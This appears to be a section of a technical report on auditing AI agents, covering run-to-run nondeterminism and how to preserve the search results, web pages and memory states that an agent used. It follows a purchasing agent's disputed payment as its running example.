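Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which a Qwen model, at temperature zero, tried to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero moved the median point of divergence from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in a long run.

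If each step in an agent's run had an independent 1% chance of a difference that mattered, about 39% of 50-step runs would contain at least one such difference. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows why a rate of variation that is harmless in a chatbot can be a problem in an agent. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts at 980 web development tasks, using the same model at temperature zero, and found that 113 tasks passed in one set but failed in the other. Some of these differences may have come from the test environment, since a tool can generate its own random numbers.

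Overall scores can stay steady while individual answers change. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. These changes would hardly affect a tendency finding about the model's accuracy, but an auditor trying to reproduce a particular answer could easily get a different one.

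### What the financial agent tests found

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian measures how often all repeated runs of a case agree. The latest version covers 2,957 runs in 12 combinations of model and task. On the data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions much more often than its tool sequences. The agents also assessed 50 invented transaction alerts. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated both its decision and its tool sequence on every alert, while Sonnet repeated its decision on 82% and its sequence on 44%. GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence more often (92%) than its decision (86%), so using the same tools in the same order does not guarantee the same decision.

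These figures depend on the number of repetitions. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and eight runs with probability 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%. He ran local models eight times per case and hosted ones three times, which makes the hosted models look more consistent than they would with the same number of runs.

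Earlier versions of the study drew much broader conclusions. Khatchadourian's abstract submitted to the ICLR conference describes 74 combinations and reports a correlation of 0.45 between repeating a decision and basing it on the evidence. It also says that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully deterministic and that the largest models needed 3.7 times as many validation samples. The latest version omits the correlation, the sample-size rule and a portfolio task whose totals and labels were inconsistent. Its tables also contradict the claim that the smaller models were all fully deterministic. On the data problems, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decision in 94% of cases and GPT-OSS 20B in 84%. Anyone citing a figure from the study should check which version it comes from.

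*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) later tested two newer hosted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times per case. It measured the average share of runs that gave the most common result, so its percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. The share was 94 to 95% for decisions but 45 to 52% for complete tool paths, including arguments and results. Some of the paths differed only in wording. In one case, however, one of Sonnet's three runs worded a search differently and missed the record of 50 similar past cases that the other two found. All three runs reached the same decision.

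### When someone else runs the model

Some hosted model names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. Khatchadourian's records contain both `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`, which includes a date, and `gemini-2.0-flash`, which doesn't. A dated name is better where the provider offers one. In *DFAH-Bench*, both providers reported the model name that the harness requested, but a provider could still have changed the model without changing its name.

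A provider can also alter the output without changing the weights, by moving the model to other chips, using a different number format, or updating the kernels, hidden instructions, safety filters or default settings. The customer's record of the settings may also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's earlier tests, the log listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests didn't include a temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default. An auditor should look for the request as sent, because a configuration file shows only the intended settings.

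One different answer is poor evidence of a silent update, because an unchanged model produced 80 versions of a biography. A better test is to send a fixed set of prompts many times, keep the answers, repeat this later and compare the two distributions. Suppose "New York City" appeared in 8 of 1,000 answers in March and in 80 of 1,000 in April. Chance would almost never produce this gap, but a change in server load might, because load affects which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks. The March sample should therefore include busy and quiet hours.

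The prompts should also resemble the audited task, because a model's handling of invoices can change while the biographies it writes stay the same. The manufacturer has to collect the first sample before any change occurs. Xin and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, TOPLOC and DiFR, for verifying which computation a provider ran despite numerical variation.

Once the provider has withdrawn a version, no test can sample from it, and its successor's answers are no substitute.

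### Choosing what to keep

The manufacturer can prepare for an audit in several ways, with different costs:

| Option | What it requires | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the outputs | A complete trace | Replay of the run, even after withdrawal | No new answers from the model |
| Keep the weights and serving stack | Downloadable weights, the same software, settings and chips | New runs, exact ones if the server is batch-invariant | Expensive, and impossible for most hosted models |
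| Estimate a distribution | Many re-runs while the version is available | A rate for each kind of behaviour, with a margin of error | Cannot reproduce one particular answer |

Storing outputs costs little and should be routine. For a hosted model, the manufacturer could also run important cases repeatedly while the provider still serves that version of the model.

Repeated runs give a less precise estimate than people may expect. If the restored March agent pays in one of fifty independent re-runs, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on their benchmark typically takes about nine complete runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. Because results vary between runs, experiments that change one part of the agent's state also need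 control forks.

### Recomputing what happened inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can also examine the original answer without generating a new one. The auditor feeds the recorded context and answer through the model, either token by token or all at once. At each position, the model computes its activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) and the probabilities for the next token. The next token always comes from the record rather than from these probabilities, so a rounding difference can change the numbers slightly but can't change the text.

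For the March payment, this would show the probability the model assigned to each token of its payment request. If the payment tool's name had a probability of 51% and the account-checking tool's name 48%, the decision was close at that step. Researchers could also use the activations to study how the model represented the February note, although finding a trace of the note there would not prove that the note influenced the decision.

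On ordinary servers, the recomputed numbers usually don't match the originals exactly. The original server processed the context in large blocks and then generated the answer one token at a time. The auditor's software may process everything together and add numbers in a different order. Xin and colleagues found that when they recomputed the probabilities of generated tokens with standard software, the results matched the originals bit for bit for only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. With Detent's fixed kernels, all 512 test outputs matched.

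The differences are usually small. Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities from its generating and training software using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In a training run that corrected for the mismatch, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. An auditor can estimate the error for a particular set-up by recomputing the same record several times with different batch sizes, and should disregard any effect smaller than the spread in the results.

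Recomputation also requires the exact tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a hosted model's log may omit reasoning that the model generated before its visible answer. Even with the right weights and tokens, a clean recomputation will produce different activations if the original server used cached results from an abandoned conversation, as in the test that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

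## How can the documents and web pages an agent read be preserved?

If a recorder saved the text that the purchasing agent received from the supplier's web page in March, a replay can return that text even though the page has since changed. But the recorded call doesn't show what else was on the page or whether another search would have found a warning, which the auditor may also want to know.

### Passages, pages and collections

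Search tools rarely give a model whole documents. They usually return short passages from several documents, and the agent may then open one of them in full. An operator can therefore keep three different things:

| What the operator keeps | What an auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The passages returned | What the agent had read when it paid | Whether the rest of the page contradicted them |
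| The full pages they came from | Whether a warning was one click away | What other searches would have returned |
| The whole collection and its search system | What the agent could have found, and how it tends to behave when it searches again | Anything outside the collection |

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these differences matter. It tests research agents, which search repeatedly to answer hard questions, on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The search tool returned the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents that people had marked as containing the answer had it in their first 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 also had a tool for opening full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question.

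The search system mattered even more. With the same documents and instructions, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly using BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and 70.1% using a newer method that compares meanings. Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. An auditor who restores the right documents but uses a different search engine is therefore testing a different agent.

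### Versioning a private collection

Suppose the manufacturer also has a searchable collection of purchasing rules, and one rule requires a phone call before anyone pays a new account. The agent searched the collection on 2 March, but the search did not return that rule. To find out why, the auditor has to rebuild the search as it stood that day.

The operator should keep every version of each document, with the dates it was in force, since somebody may have added the rule on 5 March. The search system splits these documents into passages before searching them, and a different split can separate the words "new bank account" from the sentence about the phone call. Two teams can therefore use the same collection and still search different pieces of text. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a search harness that cuts documents into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and starts a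 new one every 768 tokens, so that neighbours overlap. *BrowseComp-Plus* supplies only whole documents, so *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) had to construct its own passages.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the query, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. Vectors from two embedding models are not comparable, so upgrading the model means recomputing all of them. The old vectors take little storage, about 4 gigabytes for a million passages if each vector has 1,024 four-byte numbers. The auditor also needs the old embedding model to handle any new query, and if another company hosts that model, the company may withdraw it.

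Many systems rerank and trim search results before the agent sees them. CORE retrieves 300 candidate passages, re-scores them with a second model, keeps up to ten, and returns only the best-matching snippet from each. It also adds to the query any text the agent wrote in the same turn, and replaces snippets the agent has already seen with a short reference. The same search words can therefore return different text at two points in one run. An operator could not explain the difference from a log of the search words alone, and so should save the full input to the search system and the version and settings of each stage.

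New documents can also change the ranking of old ones. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and which words are rare depends on the whole collection. If the manufacturer has added 500 contracts since March, removing them from today's BM25 results won't necessarily restore the March order. With plain vector search, the old passages keep their order relative to each other, even when new ones appear among them.

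### Why the same documents can give different results

Comparing a query with every vector is slow when there are millions, so large systems use approximate search. A common design links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph. The search follows these links towards vectors closer to the query and keeps a list of the best candidates it has found. It misses a relevant passage if no link on its route leads there. Building the graph often involves random choices or depends on the order in which documents arrive, so rebuilding it from the same documents can produce different links and cause the search to miss different passages.

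*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a search service for testing research agents. With a candidate list of 100, the approximate search found 90.0% of the ten results that an exact search would have returned, and with a list of 500, it found 95.4%. The longer list barely improved ordinary search quality, raising the share of pages clicked by real users that appeared in the top 100 from 78.1% to 78.4%. In an audit, however, a single missed result could matter, because it could be the rule about phone calls.

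By default, the service makes the candidate list five times as long as the number of results requested. Asking for 20 results instead of 10 therefore makes the search more thorough and may change which documents appear in the first ten.

The operator can avoid these differences by saving the finished index file and the search settings along with the documents. A smaller collection may not need approximate search. For example, an exact search can compare a query with a few thousand purchasing rules one by one. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses deterministic ranking over a fixed collection of 570,000 academic papers, with word matching as the default method.

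### Citing a search in a changing collection

Saving a complete copy of the collection after every search would be wasteful. Scientists have the same problem when they publish results from a growing database. In 2015, a working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international body that develops practices for sharing research data, published 14 recommendations for addressing it, titled *Data Citation of Evolving Data*. The main idea is to store the query and the time it was run instead of a copy of the results, and to keep the database in a form that allows the query to be rerun on the data as it was at that time.

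For this to work, the database must never overwrite a record. An edit creates a new version, and a deletion only marks the end of the old one. Each version then has a start time and an end time, and a query as of time *t* uses exactly those versions for which

start ≤ *t* < end

If someone added the phone-call rule on 5 March, a search of the documents as they stood on 2 March will not return it. If the rule was already there in February, the search will include it, and the auditor can look for the fault in how the text was split or how the results were ranked.

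The recommendations also include a stable sort order, so that records with equal scores always come back in the same sequence. The operator stores a hash of the result with the query and gives the query a permanent identifier. When the auditor runs the query again, a matching hash confirms that the result is the same. After moving the data to new software, the operator should re-run old queries and check their hashes.

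The recommendations suit databases where a query has one correct answer. An approximate index built today from the March documents may return a different result, and the hash will show the difference but cannot recover the original result. For a search that led to a payment, storing the returned passages as well is safer and takes little space. If privacy law requires the manufacturer to destroy a record completely, nobody can reproduce results that included it, although the hash will still show that something is missing.

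### Saving pages from the open web

The manufacturer can save what the supplier's website sent, even though it cannot put the site itself under version control. Web archives use a file format called WARC, an international standard since 2009. A WARC file stores the request, the server's response with its headers, the address, the time and usually a hash of the content. It can also hold a page's images, style sheets and scripts as separate records. Replay software can later serve these records to a browser in place of the live site.

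A WARC file preserves more than a recording of the tool result alone, because most harnesses simplify a page before the model reads it. They may strip out menus and adverts, or convert a table to plain text. If the supplier's page listed an old account under "closed" and a new one under "current", a careless conversion could lose those headings. With both the WARC file and the converted text, an auditor can tell whether an error came from the page or the harness.

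If nobody saved the page at the time, a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have a copy. The Memento protocol, which Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson published as an internet specification in 2013, gives software a standard way to request one. The auditor's software sends the page's original address and a date, and the archive redirects the software to a capture near that date and gives the capture's date and time. The archive can also list all its captures of the page.

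The captures of the supplier's page nearest to 2 March might be from 20 February and 9 March. If both show the account the agent paid, it was probably on the page on 2 March too. If the February capture shows the old account and the March capture shows the new one, an auditor cannot tell from the archive which account the agent saw.

### What archived pages lack

An archived page can look complete and still differ from what any visitor saw. Archives often capture a page's images and other parts at different times from its main text, then show them together under a single date. A page that loads its bank details from a separate file could display a March layout with an account number from June. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) found that at most 17.9% of the archived pages it examined had all their parts and were consistent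 in time.

Scripts cause further gaps. Many pages fetch their content only after a visitor clicks or scrolls, and a crawler that does neither won't save it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that saved copies of interactive websites are inevitably incomplete for this reason. An agent tested on such copies can only follow the path that a person took when recording them.

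Sites also show different content to different visitors, depending on their country, login or browser. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that the location of an agent's IP address affected its results on live sites, and advises testers to keep that location constant. A supplier may show bank details only to customers who have logged in, which a public archive's crawler cannot do. A fraudster who controls a site could show the crawler one account number and the agent another. The only dependable record of what the agent received is therefore one made by its own harness.

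### How quickly pages change or disappear

Waiting to save a page is risky, even if the page is ordinary. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center found that, in a large sample of web pages, 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Pages that survive may have changed. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues compared web pages cited in scientific articles with archived copies from around the time of citation, and found that the content had changed for more than three quarters of the references.

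Tasks for web agents go out of date too. Mind2Web, released in 2023, is a collection of tasks on real websites with saved copies of the pages. About a year later, Pan and colleagues sampled 780 of its tasks and found that 96 (12%) had expired because the sites had changed. They had excluded tasks that mentioned particular dates, so the rate for all tasks was probably higher. In 2025, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks and judged that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference solution. The two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of decay, because the second includes tasks that are still possible but whose old solution no longer works. Outdated solutions are still a problem for an auditor, because the recorded clicks no longer lead to the same place.

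Even an attempt to save pages right away can fail. When building their collection, Chen and colleagues used an AI model to find supporting web pages for 1,142 questions, but dropped 137 of the questions because at least one supporting page could not be downloaded. The model had invented some of the addresses, and other pages were hard to download automatically.

Public archives are also losing access to some publishers, many of whom worry that AI companies will collect their articles through the archives. In August 2025 Reddit said it would restrict the Wayback Machine to its home page. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. USA Today Co. owned most of them, so the count is less representative of publishers in general than it may seem. The New York Times was also blocking the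 archive's crawlers. An auditor can no longer assume that a public archive will have a copy of a news article that an agent read this year.

A harness can save a page it was allowed to read even if the publisher blocks archive crawlers. Copyright or the site's terms may still limit the operator's right to share the copy.

### What fixed collections achieve

Like auditors, researchers who test agents on the live web have trouble reproducing their results, because scores change as pages and search engines change. Many have therefore moved their tests to fixed collections of documents.

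*BrowseComp-Plus* shows how much work a good document collection takes. Chen and colleagues began with BrowseComp, 1,266 questions that OpenAI wrote to be hard to answer by searching. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Some downloads failed, which left 1,005 questions. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages justified each clue and that a person could answer the full question from them. This left 830 questions, with about six supporting documents each.

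The researchers added misleading documents because a collection of only supporting documents would be too easy to search. They had a model break each question into about seven simpler searches, ran each one on Google, and saved up to 100 results per search. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

Because the documents are fixed, the researchers could separate faults in searching from faults in reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when they gave it all the supporting documents, compared with 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence. An auditor with a preserved collection could test the purchasing agent the same way, by putting the phone-call rule in its context. If the agent then refuses to pay, the fault was probably in the search.

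To check whether 100,000 documents were enough, Chen and colleagues enlarged the collection to 9.8 million. They call this a tenfold increase, but by their own counts it is nearly a hundredfold. With the meaning-based search, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With BM25 it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. The search methods still ranked in the same order. But the researchers tested only two weak agents, so it is less certain that a strong agent's results would hold up. Collection size is no longer much of an obstacle, as Vuong and colleagues have since tested agents on 553 million documents.

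Other environments use general crawls of the web. Ning and colleagues offer a search service over the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million popular pages from 2022, and over a newer crawl from late 2024. The service can return the saved text of a page an agent cites, even if the live page has gone. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) takes the 100 largest websites in ClueWeb22, with 18.4 million documents, and gives each site its own search index to imitate a web where an agent has to query each site separately. *DRBench Pro* (2026) runs its local research agents on a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 July 2026, which another team could obtain and use.

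A fixed collection usually preserves text, but layout also matters for agents that work from screenshots. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) provides an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks. The model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. When it read the pages' code instead, its results ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%.

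Training on one version of a site's design made agents more fragile when the design changed. After training on the oldest design, a smaller model completed 23.0% of the tasks on that design but 9.7% on the fifth, which resembles today's websites. These figures show that an auditor who saves only the text of a page cannot fairly re-run an agent that saw the page as displayed. They don't measure how fast real sites become unusable for agents, because Ishmam and Marino recreated the old designs by hand.

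### Does a frozen collection still test the agent?

A common objection to fixed collections is that an agent may behave differently on the live web, where pages are messier and search results keep changing. Several research teams have compared fixed collections with the live web.

In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave each report-writing task its own frozen set of web pages, then had two models do some of the tasks with live search instead. The overall scores barely changed, from 48.3 to 48.0 for a Qwen model and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that the frozen pages are a reliable substitute for live search. But the Qwen model's total stayed steady only because larger changes in its individual scores cancelled out. For example, the share of necessary sources it cited fell from 36.3% to 28.0%, while its score for following instructions rose by 5.6 points.

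Ning and colleagues found something similar when they switched research systems from commercial search to their fixed collection. The systems mostly kept their ranking. On individual questions, however, how well a report's citations supported its claims with one search service poorly predicted how well they did with the other. The comparison may also favour the fixed collection, because the researchers decided what a good report should cover using pages in ClueWeb22 that users had clicked on.

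Saved search results can also make an agent look better than it would on the live web. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared saved results with live search for one small model. Scores were nearly the same on tests that need no searching, but moderately lower with live search on tests that do, which the paper attributes to the high relevance of the saved documents. Every question in *BrowseComp-Plus* has its answer somewhere in the collection, whereas a real user's question may have no answer online. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebForge* that artificial websites are also too clean, so they add pop-ups, cookie notices and delays to theirs.

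Models can also rank differently on saved pages and live sites. Pan and colleagues tested 40 tasks on both. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on them, chose the right step 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the required milestones and MindAct reached 25.5%. The two scores measure different things and the sample is small, but the reversal suggests that MindAct had learned the saved pages better than it had learned to use websites in general.

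How much this matters depends on the audit finding. If the auditor wants to know how the March agent tended to behave, rerunning it on the live web in April is the wrong test, because the agent could find and act on a news report about the fraud that may have appeared since. The same thing happens when answers to researchers' tests leak onto the web. In a revised version of their paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that 3% of the answers to one difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam, had appeared on a single website. They also report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% on their questions with live Google search, between its scores with the two search methods on the fixed collection. A frozen collection can therefore be harder or easier than the live web, depending on the search method used with it.

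The more serious weakness for an auditor is that, in a re-run, the agent may open a page that it ignored in March and that the operator therefore didn't save. Having a model invent the missing page adds a new source of error. Saving the other search results and the pages one click away would cover many such cases with modest extra resources. The auditor should count the agent's requests that fell outside the saved material, because a high count means that the agent had less to work with than it did in March.

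To find out whether today's agent would pay, the auditor needs some live runs, with the payment tool connected to an imitation bank. Running the same tasks on a new frozen copy in the same week would show how much this agent's frozen and live results differ. The auditor should compare individual cases as well as averages.

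## How can an agent's memory be restored as it stood at a given moment?

An operator can preserve its agent's notes more easily than a supplier's web page because it stores the notes itself. But the agent rewrites its notes during normal work, and by late March only the merged summary of the purchasing agent's February note is left. To re-run the agent as it was on 2 March, the auditor has to recover the original note.

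### What different memories lose

| Design | How it holds the February note | What can destroy the note |
|---|---|---|
| Plain files | A line of text | The agent edits the line or rewrites the file |
| Vector store | An entry with a vector, for searching by meaning | An update replaces both the text and the vector |
| Running summary | A clause in a longer text | The next rewrite omits the clause |
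| Graph | Facts about the supplier, linked to each other | A newer fact replaces an old one |

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) compares how two memory products handle a new fact that conflicts with an old one. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, overwrites or deletes the old fact, so the evidence of what the agent knew before is lost. Zep, which stores facts in a graph, keeps the old fact and records the date it stopped being true.

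Merging and summarising do damage that is harder to notice, because the result still looks correct. The summary's "supplier changed banks" is firmer than the February note, because it leaves out that nobody had confirmed the change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. In another test they cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average.

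An agent can forget a note by deleting it or by lowering its score so that searches seldom return it. Ding and colleagues point out that a note with a lowered score is still in the store, and the right query can find it. Deletion can also be incomplete, since an earlier summary may still contain the deleted fact.

### Copies and logs

The simplest protection is to copy the whole memory periodically. A copy from the night of 1 March would contain the February note but nothing the agent wrote on the morning of 2 March. If the agent wrote a note and merged it on the same day, no nightly copy would include it.

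An append-only log avoids these gaps. The memory software adds an entry for every change and never edits earlier entries. To restore the memory, the auditor starts with an empty store, or the last copy made before the chosen moment, and applies the logged changes up to that moment.

The log has to contain the result of each change. If an entry contains only the instruction "merge notes 14 and 17", the auditor must ask a model to merge them again, and the model may word the summary differently. The log also has to include every change. If an employee corrects a memory file by hand, the correction won't be logged, but the auditor can find the difference by comparing the rebuilt memory with a nightly copy. This is a good reason to keep both the log and the nightly copies.

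*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by saving a full copy of the memory and a log entry at every write. This makes restoring fast, but without compression, 10,000 writes to a 5-megabyte memory would produce about 50 gigabytes of copies. Saving a copy each night and logging the changes in between takes far less space, and a restore has to apply at most one day's changes.

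ChronoMem is designed to let users undo changes, which makes it risky to use directly in an audit. Its rollback deletes every version after the chosen one, so restoring the live memory to 2 March would erase the record of the later clean-up. The auditor should restore the memory into a separate copy. ChronoMem also lets a user describe the desired version in words, but it picked the right version only 20.5% of the time on one set of long conversations, so an exact time or version number is safer.

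Restoring an agent's old memory can produce more accurate answers than giving today's agent the full history and telling it to ignore everything after 2 March. Su and colleagues compared the two approaches using three small models. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct ones when ChronoMem restored the old memory first, compared with 19.3% when the model had the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part.

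### What the agent believed about an earlier date

A memory entry can have two dates, the date the agent recorded it and the date from which it is supposed to be true. Databases that keep both are called bitemporal. Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains these entries about the supplier:

| Recorded | Entry | True from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Supplier banks with A | 12 January |
| 10 February | Supplier emailed that it banks with B from 1 February. Nobody has confirmed this by phone. Check the website | 1 February |
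| 9 March | Supplier changed banks, details on website (replaces the February note) | 1 February |
| 23 March | Supplier says by phone that it never left A (replaces the 9 March summary) | 1 February |

To restore the agent's memory as it stood on 2 March, the auditor takes every entry that had been recorded by that date and not yet replaced by a later one. This returns the January entry and the February note in its original wording.

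The auditor can also ask what the agent believed on 2 March about the supplier's bank on 15 February. Two entries in the restored memory apply to 15 February, and the later one lists B as unconfirmed. Asked the same question on 5 February, the agent would have said A, because the email had not arrived. After the phone call on 23 March, it would say A again. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a bitemporal search engine, explains that a query by recording date reconstructs the answer the system would have given at that time, not the state of the world at that time.

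With only one date per entry, the auditor could not tell whether the agent was right on 2 March. The agent was right if the supplier had moved to B in February and back to A after the payment, but wrong if the supplier had never left A. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the same point about audits in general, that a memory with one date per entry shows only that the agent's belief has changed.

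Some systems that can answer questions about the past still use only one date for each fact. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that keeps old values and can return the one in force on a given day. But the memory dates each fact from the message that stated it, even if the message says "we migrated last Tuesday". It would date the supplier's correction from 23 March and still answer B for 15 February.

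Keeping two dates takes more work, and the second has to be recorded correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping both for agents that run for weeks or months, that regulators require to be auditable, or whose decisions depend on past conditions. A purchasing agent fits all of these descriptions. A model may misread a date in an email, so it also helps to keep the original message, as the memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) does.

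### What a copy of the notes can miss

An auditor who has every note from 2 March may still get different search results because, as with a document collection, the search also depends on the vectors, the index and the embedding model. ChronoMem restores its own store first and then tries to update any outside search index, so the notes and the index may disagree if the update fails.

Agent memories also contain information about their own use. *MemX* (2026) describes a memory system that ranks notes partly by how often and how recently searches have returned them. The recency score is

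2^(−d/30)

where d is the number of days since a search last returned the note. This score has a weight of 0.25 in the total. A note that no search has returned for 30 days has a recency score of 0.5, which adds 0.125 to its total. If an auditor's search now returns it, the score goes back to 1 and adds 0.25. The note can then overtake another that was up to 0.125 ahead, and the agent may read different notes the next day because an auditor looked at its memory.

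The effect of an extra search depends on how the ranking is weighted. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tests a ranking adapted from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a community of agents. This ranking gives recency a weight of 0.5, similarity to the query 3 and importance 2, so one extra search would change the order less often than if recency had more weight.

Reading the memory changes these scores, so a log that records only writes is not enough to restore them. Either the log must also include reads, or the copies must include the counters. The auditor must also set the search software's clock to 2 March. If it uses today's date, all the recency scores shrink, and so do the differences between them, which can change the ranking.

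Inspection should therefore be read-only. An auditor can work on a copy, or use a search mode that doesn't update the counters. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a memory with such a mode. When the harness adds memories to the context automatically, their activation scores stay the same, and only the agent's deliberate searches raise them. Orogat and Mansour propose that reading should change the memory in every system, so that useful notes gain importance and survive later clean-ups. That may improve an agent's memory, but it would make a read-only mode more important for auditors.

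A search function for past dates can also rank notes differently from the search the agent used. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) presents a store with one index for current notes and another for all versions. To search a past date, the store fetches ten times as many candidates as it needs from the index of all versions, then discards those that do not fit the date. The ordinary search put the answer in its top ten results for five of eight questions involving time, while the search by date did so for three. The sample is tiny, but the difference clearly arises because old versions take up places among the candidates. An auditor who wants to know what the agent would have found should rebuild the memory of 2 March as a separate store and use the ordinary search on it.

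### Stored, retrieved and used

An auditor cannot assume that the model read every note in the restored memory. LEDGER, for example, keeps claims from less trusted sources that conflict with what the user said, but never returns them to the agent.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, measured the difference between what a memory contains and what its search returns. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past experiences, personality and preferences. An agent helped each user with tasks in which these facts could come up without being asked for directly. Another model then tried to reconstruct the facts, first from the whole memory store and then from only the five items that the memory's search returned for each fact. A third model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

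Three of the four memory systems had average scores of 0.611 to 0.624 when the reading model had the full store, and 0.473 to 0.540 when it had only the top five items found by search. Verbatim transcripts scored highest with the full store, while a system that writes and links short notes scored highest with search. The fourth system had stored more text than the reading model's context could hold. It scored 0.130 with the full store and 0.465 with five items, so an auditor needs to read a very large memory in parts.

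An auditor who reads the full store can therefore overestimate what the agent knew, while one who searches it can miss facts it contains. One-off events were the hardest facts to recover. Even with the full store, the three systems scored 0.416 to 0.451 on them, compared with 0.759 to 0.773 on preferences about how the assistant should help. The February note concerns a one-off event, an email that nobody followed up. However, the users were invented and models did the grading, so the gaps may differ in size for a company's records.

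The agent may also ignore a memory it retrieves. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems. A judging model compared each memory that reached an agent with everything else the agent could see at the time, then followed the agent's later actions. Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left 51 to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system.

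The comparison with the rest of the context is important. The February note said to check the website, and the agent did, but if it had already planned to do so before reading the note, the action would not show that the note influenced it. The judging model also had the correct solution to each coding task, which an auditor of a payment would not have. Xu and colleagues describe their verdicts as observations of what happened, which cannot show what the agent would have done without the memory.

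Search logs alone are weaker evidence. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) shows that whether an auditor can determine each memory's contribution from a log depends on which memories the searches returned together. For example, if every search that returned the February note also returned the supplier's address, the auditor could not separate their effects using the log. To establish the note's influence, the auditor would need to run the agent with and without it and compare the results.

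### Where a memory came from

Once the auditor has the 9 March summary, they can look for the notes it was made from. The chain of sources and rewrites that led to a memory is called its provenance or lineage. Ding and colleagues argue that software must record this chain when it writes and changes a memory, and must link each action to the memories that influenced it when the agent acts. Otherwise an auditor can inspect only the current text. A similar old note might suggest where the summary came from, but could not prove it. If the harness recorded a full trace of the merge at the time, the trace would show which notes the model received.

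Few researchers have worked on restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 88 deal with auditing its use and 27 with rolling it back, and a work can count in more than one category. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on auditing and rollback, so missed works are unlikely to explain the imbalance. The 27 works on rollback include work on restoring a stored fact and on the harder tasks of undoing a half-finished job and reversing an effect in the outside world.

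Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness should write a record whenever it moves information between the agent's stores. They define eight such transfers:

- observing the environment
- assembling the context
- compacting it
- writing a memory
- merging memories
- taking an action
- rolling back
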